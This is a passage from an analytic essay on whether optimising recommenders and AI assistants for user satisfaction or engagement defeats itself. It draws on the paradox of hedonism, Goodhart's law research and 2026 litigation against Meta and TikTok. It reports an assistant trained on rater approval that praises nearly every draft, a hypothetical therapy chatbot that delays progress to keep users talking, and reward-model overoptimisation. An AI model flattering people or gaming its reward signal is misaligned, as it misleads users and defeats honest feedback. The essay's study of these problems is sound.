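A theoretical model by Samsun Knight also lends some support to this view. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports that, in the model, very accurate recommendations can become boring over time, and a little randomness tends to raise long-term satisfaction by helping people discover new tastes. The model shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. The remedy suggests that the fault lies in serving people's current tastes too narrowly, and a recommender that aimed at satisfaction over several years might avoid the problem.

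Dietz's own solution to the paradox is what he calls the backgrounding move. A hedonist can say that hiking itself is what is good for someone, and that it is good for them because they take pleasure in it. The hedonist can then want to hike for its own sake, and would lose interest only if they came to believe that hiking gave them no pleasure. Similarly, developers who think an assistant is worthwhile only if it satisfies people could still train it to get spreadsheets right, and use satisfaction to check whether correct spreadsheets are what people need.

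### Praise, advice and company

According to Stocker's special-goods explanation, people who seek only their own pleasure miss out on friendship. This explanation may apply to more users. People who aim only at someone else's pleasure can also fall short as friends. A hospital patient whose visitors came only to cheer her up might wish they had come because they missed her. People seem to value praise, advice and company partly because the person offering them isn't doing so to please.

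*Please Like This Paper* (Lucy McDonald, 2021) makes a related point about esteem, citing Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit's argument that nobody can buy another person's good opinion. If you pay a critic to admire your paintings, you get only a favourable review. But people can buy likes, and "click farms" pay workers to like thousands of posts a day. McDonald concludes that likes don't reliably measure esteem. She thinks a like is closer to a nod, a friendly sign that somebody has seen the post, and many people like their friends' posts out of obligation without really reading them.

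McDonald worries less about the like button itself than about the public tally beside each post, which keeps reminding people how much attention they could be getting. In her view, this tempts them to post shocking things they haven't checked, or to gather followers who already agree with them. People who do this resemble Elster's showy artists, since they may collect many likes without anyone thinking better of them. McDonald calls these effects somewhat speculative and says firmer conclusions would need robust empirical evidence.

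Her account of likes is also a reason to doubt that pleasing someone requires sincerity. If a colleague likes the news that you have published a paper, she says, you will probably welcome the like even though it doesn't mean that the colleague likes the paper, or you. People similarly enjoy a warm greeting from someone who greets everyone warmly. Sincerity seems to matter much more when a pleasing remark is meant to give you information.

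### A writer asks about a draft

Suppose Nadia has finished a novel and wants to know whether it is ready to send to agents. She wants the book to be good, which is an independent desire. Hearing that it is ready would please her because she would then believe it is good.

Say she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the draft is ready. She has a candid friend who says yes to 80% of drafts that are ready and 20% of drafts that aren't. If the friend says yes, the chance that hers is ready rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%.

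Now suppose Nadia asks an assistant like the one that learned from raters' slight preference for praise and ended up praising weak business plans 98% of the time. It says yes to 99% of drafts that are ready and 98% of those that aren't. If it says yes to hers, the chance that the draft is ready rises from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98), or about 50.3%. If she knows how readily it praises drafts, its yes gives her almost no reason to be pleased.

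This is probably the clearest case in which optimising for satisfaction resembles the paradox of hedonism. Praise pleases people largely because it is evidence of something they care about, and if an assistant praises everyone, its praise is no longer evidence. The problem would remain even if developers could measure Nadia's satisfaction perfectly, because her pleasure depends on her thinking that the assistant would have told her if the draft was bad.

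The same goes for advice. If the assistant suggests cutting chapter three, Nadia may wonder whether it would have done so if she had sounded fonder of the chapter. Training the assistant to be more candid still wouldn't let it give her everything her friend does. He gave up an evening to read the book and texted at midnight to ask whether the sister dies, and part of Nadia's pleasure is that he wanted to know.

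### Serving people without trying to please them

In *Machine Love* (2023), the AI researcher Joel Lehman tries to describe software that supports people without aiming at their momentary pleasure. He borrows from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill consisting of care, responsibility, respect and knowledge. Respect here means wanting someone to grow in their own way, "and not for the purpose of serving me". Lehman doesn't want machines to pretend to have feelings or replace human relationships. He would rather lonely people had a social network that helps them meet each other than an AI companion.

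Lehman also built a simulation to show how engagement can rise while flourishing falls. A simple agent searches a grid for squares that meet five needs, taken in order from food and shelter up to self-fulfilment. Each square has a *salience*, which determines how strongly it attracts the agent, and a *replenishment rate*, which determines how fast it meets the need. In a supportive grid, the most attractive squares also meet needs fastest. Lehman then added squares that looked like excellent sources of belonging but met the need slowly. The agent spent longer on them, which raised engagement but left less time for its higher needs, and on average it met fewer needs.

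In a second experiment, Lehman started with a supportive grid and let an optimiser change the squares for belonging. When the optimiser was set to maximise engagement, engagement and flourishing rose together until it began filling the grid with attractive squares that barely worked, which raised engagement further. When it was set to maximise flourishing, both rose, engagement as a by-product.

The simulation supports Elster's idea only weakly, though that last result resembles it. Optimising directly for flourishing produced it, so the trouble in the other run came from optimising for engagement instead. Lehman also gave the agent a fixed rule of preferring whatever was most salient, and he describes the results as intuitive given his assumptions.

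Lehman doesn't think real software could maximise flourishing so easily. Researchers disagree about what flourishing is, and many of them include autonomy and overcoming challenges in it. A system that pushed people towards whatever statistically improves wellbeing might become paternalistic or manipulative, and so damage part of what it was trying to increase. This is closer to the paradox of hedonism. Someone who has climbed a hill enjoys the view partly because they climbed it, so a service that took them up by cable car to give them the same enjoyment would fail.

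### Pleasing people who don't notice

The main objection to this view is that trying to please people works if they don't notice it. Nadia discounts the assistant's praise only because she knows how often it praises. If she thought it was as candid as her friend, she would be delighted. On Dietz's own theory, pleasure depends on belief, and a false belief is enough. The praise would work like Miranda's placebo, which cures her as long as she thinks it contains a real drug.

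Elster considers a version of this objection, that one could produce the desired effect in other people by faking the behaviour that normally produces it. He tries to answer it, but his claim that nobody can ever intentionally bring about these states still looks too strong when the state is in someone else's mind, since flattery often works. You can't make yourself spontaneous by trying, because you are aware that you are trying, but you can often impress other people if they don't notice the effort.

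Defenders of the view can reply that an assistant's flattery is hard to hide, because it answers the same person hundreds of times and millions of others who can compare its responses. Nadia might paste in a chapter she knows is terrible and get the same warm response, or she might collect thirty rejections from agents. She may then distrust the assistant even when its praise is deserved.

This reply makes the view more modest: pleasing people now defeats itself only to the extent that they discover or suspect what is going on. Some may never find out. If Nadia goes on happily believing that a bad novel is good, the assistant has succeeded in pleasing her. It may still have served her badly, but the paradox of hedonism doesn't explain why. Others may know and not mind, like a shopper who enjoys hearing that a coat suits them from someone who says so to every customer.

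### What happens when people learn the source

Some experiments help show how much people's pleasure in a sympathetic reply depends on what they believe about it. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) gave each person a reply written by an AI or a human and told them which had written it, sometimes falsely (Labroots, 2024). This let the researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the supposed author.

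AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard if they believed a reply came from an AI. In a follow-up study, outside raters judged that the AI was better at sticking to emotional support than human writers, who tended to offer too many practical suggestions.

The effect of the label fits the special-goods explanation, since something other than the words affected how much people valued them. The effect of the words is awkward for Elster, because feeling heard seems a likely example of a state that nobody can produce by aiming at it, yet software produced it better than people did. The AI was presumably trained partly on human approval, as most assistants were by then. The human writers who offered practical suggestions may have been sincerely trying to help, but their suggestions seem to have made people feel less heard.

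Knowing that an AI wrote a reply doesn't always make people rate it lower. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, a post on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues, published in January 2026, in which people chose whether to receive an empathetic reply from a human or from ChatGPT. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. They presumably knew which was which, since they had just made the choice. People may therefore want sympathy from a person for reasons that their ratings of the reply don't capture.

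People don't discount everything an AI writes. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, regardless of whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most people believed the label. An argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but sympathy may be worth less if nobody feels it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments used different messages and measured different things.

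None of these experiments tested the effect of motive. Someone who learns that a reply came from an AI may feel less heard because they think it was written to please them, but also because they think that nobody spent time on it, that its author has never been sad, or that nobody will wonder tomorrow how they are doing. To isolate motive, researchers would have to keep the supposed author the same and vary its supposed purpose. For instance, they could tell all participants that a reply came from an AI, but tell only half of them that its developers had trained it to be liked.

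## The view that the wrong thing is being measured

Some computer scientists and economists think feeds go wrong because companies infer satisfaction from what people do, and people often do things they don't much want to do. This is a simpler problem than the one with Nadia's assistant. On this view, trying to satisfy users isn't self-defeating, and a company could succeed at it if it knew how satisfied they were.

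This is close to the incompetence account of the paradox of hedonism, except that the company misjudges what will please other people, not itself.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the most detailed version of this view in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

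One mathematical model describes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from chasing advertising revenue. Users look at one item after another, and each has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all.

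Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p*, or moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self into taking another.
- *q*, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v*, or value, is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is what the user could have got from doing something else in the time one item takes.

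While the reflective self wants more, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the items are worth nothing to the user, who loses *W* on each one until an item fails to hook them. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. The expected session length, E[T], and the expected benefit to the user, E[S], are therefore:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

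E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second formula gives a negative number, the reflective self stays away, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *W* is 1, and that a feed starts with *v* at 3, *q* at 0.8 and no moreishness. The company can then make it more like salad, by finding content that stays interesting for longer, or more like chips:

| Feed | p | q | Session length E[T] | Benefit E[S] |
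|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 items | 10 |
| More like salad | 0 | 0.9 | 10 items | 20 |
| More like chips | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 items | 5 |
| Even more like chips | 10/11 | 0.8 | 15 items | 0 |

Sessions double in length whether the company adds salad or chips, but salad doubles the benefit to the user and chips halve it. An A/B test that measured only session length would show no difference between the two changes.

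The last row shows the most engaging feed the company can make by adding moreishness alone. The user only just breaks even, and would stop visiting if the feed became any more moreish. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare quitting in this way to going "cold turkey", and observe that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

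A moreish feed isn't always bad, because things that grab people's attention may also be more enjoyable. If value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + *p* in the example, the best feed for the user has a *p* of about 0.55 and gives a benefit of 11.5, compared with 10 for a feed with no moreishness. Maximising engagement would push *p* to about 0.94, where the benefit is zero again.

### When engagement misleads

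Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content a platform could show isn't the best for the user, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value.

A longer span combined with lower value can mislead a company even if users have no impulsive self. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap, and a single short video would be worth 6 to them, a benefit of 5 after subtracting *W*. If the platform instead offers a series, and they need an average of five videos worth 1.5 each, the benefit falls to 2.5 while the session becomes five times as long. Watching the series is still better than leaving the tap to drip, so the viewer isn't acting on impulse. An assistant that gave its answer a little at a time could have the same effect.

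Engagement is a fairly safe target if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if *p* never exceeds 0.1, *v* is always within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed has sessions of 10 items, a bound from Kleinberg and colleagues implies that maximising engagement reduces the user's benefit by at most about 2.3, out of a possible total of around 20.

The model doesn't show that engagement optimisation leaves people worse off than if they had never used the platform. The reflective self correctly predicts how a visit will go, so it avoids any feed that would do net harm. Users could end up worse off only if they underestimated how long they would get stuck, or came across the content without choosing to visit, as when a friend's message contains an embedded video. The model also assumes that people's tastes and habits stay the same, so it leaves out the possibility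 that a feed gradually changes what they want.

### Training the algorithm

Users might be able to correct the company's mistake by being careful about what they click on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models how hard this would be. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each suggestion, but their impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm learns from users' choices and suggests whatever it expects to keep them engaged longest.

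One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Suppose they typically listen to ten songs in a row once the singer comes on, but only four calm ones. If they always accept calm music, they have to turn down the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music becomes the better suggestion for the algorithm. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better suggestions later.

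Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how far ahead users plan. Shirali proves that those who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards what they want. For everyone else, the algorithm in effect decides, and it favours what holds them longest. The horizon can be long, partly because the algorithm also learns from other users, many of whom may be happy to hear the singer all day.

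Users can steer recommendations with much less foresight if they can press a button that takes a little effort and does nothing for them except show that they object to a suggestion. The "not interested" option on X is roughly such a button. Behaviour can therefore reveal what the reflective self wants, but mostly when people make an effort to show it.

Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot might keep users talking by validating their feelings while delaying real progress, and users would have to cut short conversations they were enjoying to teach it not to do this.

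### Temptation and enrichment

A platform that knew exactly what was good for its users could still fail if it simply recommended those things. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, recall that one of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

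Their model gives each item two scores for each user. *Enrichment* is the value the user gets from consuming it, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two, and they can always do something off the platform instead. Suppose that Sam gives enrichment a weight of 40% and temptation a weight of 60%, and has these options:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted average |
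|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Thriller | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling on another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Revising for an exam | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

On an evening when Sam would otherwise be scrolling, if the platform recommends only the documentary, Sam keeps scrolling and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the thriller, Sam watches it and gets 6. Adding the documentary to the list doesn't help, because Sam still picks the thriller. The night before an exam, the thriller would do harm by tempting Sam away from revision, so the platform would do better to recommend nothing.

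Anwar and his co-authors prove that the best strategy is always to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user might do instead. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In simulations and on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, their method beat recommenders that ignored temptation. The method relies partly on ratings because the researchers assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The researchers think the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people have usually consumed a post by the time they have seen it.

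On this model, a platform that takes into account how people choose can make enrichment its only aim and succeed. The *Lawrence of Arabia* example looks a bit like a case of the paradox because always recommending the most enriching film can produce less enrichment, but this happens because the platform ignores how people choose.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies a similar idea to outings. Two people who visit the same places may feel very differently about the journey, so a system that matches people by where they go could recommend a trip that one of them would regret. The paper proposes that a recommender should recommend nothing, or suggest something safer, when a trip is likely to leave the user worse off.

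### What the right thing would be

Anyone who says that companies measure the wrong thing needs to explain what the right thing is. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that research on recommender systems lacks such an explanation. Researchers usually justify these systems by saying that they estimate people's preferences and help to satisfy them, which makes people better off. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since discredited. They also doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

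This criticism applies less to models with temptation or two selves, because they don't assume that people choose what is best for them, but it still partly applies. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, which some people would dispute. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means what people say they want, what benefits them in the long run, or something else.

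What people say they want can differ a lot from what would benefit them. Someone might say they want more political news when they would benefit more from going to bed early. A survey asking whether last night's feed was worthwhile might capture one, both or neither. Until researchers say what the survey is meant to measure, it is hard to know whether its answers are more accurate than clicks or just different.

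### Why noise alone does no harm

If a measure's errors are random, optimising it usually helps less than people hope but doesn't backfire.

Suppose the value of videos varies around an average of zero with a variance of 1. A company can see only a score, which is the value plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1. If both follow the normal distribution, then:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

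A video that scores 3 has an expected value of 3 × 1/2, or 1.5. If the error has a variance of 4 instead, the expected value is 3 × 1/5, or 0.6. High-scoring videos are less good than they look but still better than average, and a video that scores 6 has a higher expected value than one that scores 3.

Very uneven errors can wipe out this gain. If a prankster gave a billion fake views to each of a few randomly chosen videos, the top of the chart would consist entirely of random videos, and a company that showed people only those would do no better than one that ignored views altogether. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors are independent of value but extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, then raising the score an item needs to qualify eventually brings the expected value of the chosen items back to the overall average, but not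 below it.

Errors can make people worse off than that only if they are related to value. If the prankster deliberately promotes bad videos, the top of the chart will be worse than a random selection. Worse videos might also tend to have larger errors. If the covariance between value and error is −1.5 and the error variance is again 4, a video that scores 3 has an expected value of 3 × (1 − 1.5)/(1 + 4 − 3), or −0.75.

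In that last example, however, the score was a bad guide from the start, because better videos score lower on average across the whole range. A company could discover this by surveying a few hundred viewers. A metric that works until someone optimises it is harder to guard against.

### A budget for value and compulsion

Suppose a video's makers have 10 units of effort to divide between making it worthwhile (*v*) and making it compulsive (*c*), perhaps with cliffhangers and countdowns. Compulsive features hold viewers especially well, so the metric is *v* + 2*c*. But they are bad for viewers, whose wellbeing is *v* − *c*.

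| Value v | Compulsion c | Metric v + 2c | Wellbeing v − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Each unit of effort moved from value to compulsion raises the metric by 1 and lowers wellbeing by 2. Maximising the metric therefore minimises viewers' wellbeing. Unlike in the chips and salad model, their wellbeing can fall below zero, because this model does not let them leave.

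The metric could still have looked good beforehand. Suppose most videos used to come from amateurs who put in varying amounts of effort and rarely thought about compulsion. If value had a variance of 4 among their videos, compulsion had a variance of only 0.5, and the two were independent, the metric would have correlated with wellbeing at about 0.58. A company that checked this would have had a decent reason to adopt the metric. The relationship breaks down once video makers have no effort to spare and start sacrificing value to increase compulsion.

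Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can weaken its link to the goal. Here they are with examples from feeds:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for errors | A dull video ranks highly because many people fell asleep with it on |
| Extremal | Very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship fails | Watch time tracks enjoyment up to an hour a night, but not at six hours |
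| Causal | An intervention raises the score without going through the goal | Autoplay raises watch time without improving any of the videos |
| Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the measure | Uploaders use misleading thumbnails to get clicks |

The examples with independent errors are regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable with any inexact measure, but they note that items with high scores are still better than average in their simple model of it. The budget example could be extremal or adversarial. It is extremal if the company searches a huge library for the highest scores and finds a few extremely compulsive videos, because these fall outside the range in which it checked the metric. It is adversarial if the company pays uploaders by the metric and they change what they make. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such incentives to the story of a colonial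 government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them.

*CHASE* (2026) studies an adversarial case, in which outside agents rewrite content to suit a fixed ranking system. It contrasts this with most research on Goodhart effects in machine learning, where developers train the model itself to score well. Feeds face the adversarial problem more than assistants do, because millions of people make a living from what feeds show. An assistant writes its own answers, so praise can crowd out criticism without anyone outside gaming the measure.

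### Leaving out something good

The metric in the budget example rewards something harmful, but maximising a metric can also do harm when it counts only good things and leaves others out. Neth examines this case in *Against Proxy Optimization*. If resources are limited, anything spent on an omitted good could go towards a counted one instead, so someone who fully maximises the metric will reduce every omitted good to its minimum. Neth takes this result from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

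In one of Neth's examples, happiness and beauty matter equally, but the metric measures only happiness, and each extra unit of either takes more resources than the last. The best world those resources allow has about 3.32 units of each. Maximising the metric gives about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for a world that started with 3 units of each, but raises it slightly for a world that started with 2 of each.

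Neth concludes that if a metric omits some good that people currently have, and losing that good entirely would outweigh any improvement elsewhere, then maximising the metric will eventually leave things worse than they are now. For instance, a feed that maximises amusement might keep people awake, and those who sleep well have more to lose than those who already stay up late. The result concerns the long run, so it doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe.

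In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a metric too much is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They show that which form applies depends on how common very large errors in the metric are. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that these errors are independent of the goal. They find that if both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, optimisation keeps helping, even though the metric becomes a poor guide to which of the top items is best. But they also construct a case in which huge errors are fairly common and go with low values of the goal, so pushing the metric up drives the goal down to its minimum.

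Drawing on these results, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can work out how the errors are distributed or find in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm. They think harm is a plausible default if optimisation continues, and call for a limit on optimisation. The proofs cover only particular distributions, so their claim about the default is partly a judgement about how many things a metric is likely to leave out.

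A 2023 experiment cited by both Neth and *CHASE* provides evidence that such a turning point can occur. In it, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that optimising for a learned reward model eventually lowered performance on a separate reward model that stood in for the true goal. They could see the decline because they had the second model to compare against. A company with only engagement data would see the metric continue to rise.

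### Whether a bad proxy is self-defeating

Neth argues that trying to do good by maximising some function is often self-defeating in the long run. In a sense this is right, since a company that tries to raise wellbeing by maximising *v* + 2*c* produces less of it than if it had left the videos alone.

However, the fault lies in the metric rather than the aim. If the company could see *v* − *c* and maximised that, uploaders would put all their effort into value, and viewers would get the full 10. Choosing the wrong metric, though understandable, is arguably the kind of mistake that Parfit excluded from self-defeat. The party guest, by contrast, might enjoy the party even less with a perfectly accurate pleasure meter strapped to their wrist, because they would keep looking at it.

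## Views on which nothing defeats itself: the firm gets what it wants, or the user does

Kleinberg and his co-authors imagined a company that wanted only to make its users happy but misread their behaviour. A real company might understand its users, know that they would be better off with salad, and still serve chips because chips make more money. This wouldn't be self-defeating, because the company's aim is to make money. The users would lose out because of an ordinary conflict of interest, as tenants do when their landlord saves money by not fixing the boiler.

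Many defenders of feeds and assistants agree that nothing has defeated itself, but they think this is because users are getting what they want.

### How companies make money from time

A company that sells advertising earns roughly:

revenue = users × hours per user × adverts per hour × price per advert

An extra hour is therefore worth about the same to the company whether the user enjoyed it or regrets it.

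Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of use brings in no direct revenue, and for an AI assistant it adds to the company's computing costs. The company needs people to renew, which usually gives it some reason to encourage use, since people rarely keep paying for something they never open. But some gyms have profited from members who stayed at home. In a 2006 study, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that gym members on monthly contracts paid over $17 per visit, although they could have bought passes at $10 a visit.

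Some companies charge for usage instead, as AI developers do when they bill other businesses for each chunk of text a model reads or writes. Revenue then rises with use, as it does with advertising, but the customer sees the bill. A company earns more when its coding assistant needs five attempts to fix a bug than when it fixes the bug straight away, until the customer notices and switches.

The salad-like and chip-like feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model show why this matters. Both hold people for 10 items per session. If we treat the benefit to the user as an amount in cents, and suppose that advertisers pay 1 cent per item, the two feeds compare like this:

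| | More like salad | More like chips |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the user | 20 cents | 5 cents |
| Advertising revenue | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Most that a well-informed user would pay | 20 cents | 5 cents |

An advertising company has no reason to prefer salad, but a company that charges its users does.

This depends on users knowing how they will behave. Suppose someone opens the chip-like feed expecting to stop after five items and get a benefit worth 10 cents. A fee of 5 cents per session and a price of 1 cent per item look equally good to them. In fact they take 10 items and get a benefit worth 5 cents, so they break even with the fee but lose 5 cents if they pay per item. Usage pricing could therefore be the worst arrangement for people who take more items than they expect to.

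Companies can also combine these methods. When OpenAI announced adverts for the cheaper versions of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it didn't optimise for time spent in the app, but advertising gives it more reason to start doing so.

### Competition and collective traps

In *Addictive Platforms* (2023), the economists Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim show how competition can harm users, even though a rival could offer them something better. In their model, making a service more addictive lowers what people get from joining it but makes each further minute more tempting. If people have little time to spare, a platform without rivals gains little from being addictive, since it gets most of that time anyway. Platforms with rivals become more addictive to take time from each other, which can leave users worse off. In that case, users may benefit from limits on how long they can use each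 platform, or from letting platforms charge.

People can also get stuck with a product that nobody finds compulsive. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jimenez and Christopher Roth studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, first circulated in 2023. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which economists would normally take as a sign that students benefit from these apps. The researchers then asked about deactivating along with other students at the same university. On average, students would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

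The likely explanation is that a student who is the only one to leave misses the jokes and the party invitations, but there is much less to miss if everyone leaves. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the app existed.

This is like a concert where everyone stands up to see better. Collectively, the students' choices defeat their own aims, but the company achieves its aim. It can know exactly what students want and still keep users who wish the product would disappear. However, the study covers only students over four weeks, and few of them have probably had much practice imagining a campus without Instagram.

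### Trials and investigations

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, makes the conflict-of-interest argument bluntly. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April alleging that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, refuses to put children's safety "ahead of engagement, advertising revenue, and profit". He was speaking as the state's lawyer during a case.

A judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled on the case in August, finding that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement, that these features were harmful to teenagers, and that Meta's platforms had substantially contributed to a public nuisance (*Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). A jury had already imposed $375 million in penalties in March for breaches of consumer protection law.

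Some of the evidence came from Meta's own files. A 2020 presentation about teenagers included a diagram with arrows from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. The computer scientist Narayanan testified that Meta could have asked users more often what they valued and measured value over longer periods. If Meta knew about the harm and had alternatives, it is harder to argue that the company simply misread its users.

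Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court may order a factory to stop polluting but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its products, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution. The comparison also suits the conflict-of-interest view, because a factory that pollutes a river can still be very good at making its products. Factories mostly harm their neighbours rather than their customers. Many of these children were Meta's users, but its paying customers are mainly advertisers.

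A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, limit under-18s in the state to 90 hours a month and hide their like counts by default (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal. The judge left autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations alone because rivals use them too, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. His reasoning holds in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where a company that gives up an addictive feature on its own loses users' time to its rivals.

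The ruling is weaker evidence about cause and effect than its wording suggests. One of the state's experts estimated that 21% of the New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern wouldn't have had it without social media. He based this largely on a 2023 survey and adjusted for other factors it had recorded, but such adjustments can't rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. Meta's experts said that the research didn't definitively establish causation, but the judge thought they had looked at the evidence too narrowly. He also recognised that the platforms are valuable to many people.

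In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In the next two test cases, which were due to be heard together in the autumn, the teenage plaintiffs settled before a verdict with Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and on 2 November with Snap, the last defendant, as Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported. Thousands of lawsuits remain, and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

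In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). This is the largest sum so far in the cases about harm to young people, but a settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

The European Union has not reached a final decision about TikTok. Its executive, the European Commission, has issued three sets of preliminary findings against the company this year under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), from February, covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, which the Commission describes as shifting users' brains into "autopilot mode". A second set, in July,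 concerned the protection of minors.

The third, published on 6 November, is about "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or dieting is shown many more. Investigators analysed around 20,000 videos, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). Officials argued that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can respond before the Commission decides, and could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue.

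The Commission seems to hold two views of what went wrong. One official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model", which suggests a conflict of interest. But the Commission also wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch, which is the natural remedy if TikTok has been measuring the wrong thing. If TikTok earns more from viewing time, it may have little reason to make the new measure work well.

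### When harming users costs the company

If users who have a bad time eventually leave, a company that cares about next year's revenue has a selfish reason to treat them well. The apparent conflict of interest might then just result from the company's short-sightedness.

The best evidence for this comes from Pandora, an internet radio service. In an experiment that Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov reported in 2018, Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of adverts per hour, and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. People who heard more adverts listened for fewer hours and on fewer days, and were less likely to be listening at all by the end. The effect was about three times as large as a month-long experiment would have found.

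*Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), by Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, describes a similar effect at Google, where people who saw poor adverts in search results learned to ignore later ones. Partly because of this research, Google halved the number of adverts in mobile search. In Facebook's year-long test of notifications, sending more eventually lowered engagement. This result also contradicts the diagram in Meta's presentation about teenagers, at least for Facebook's users as a whole.

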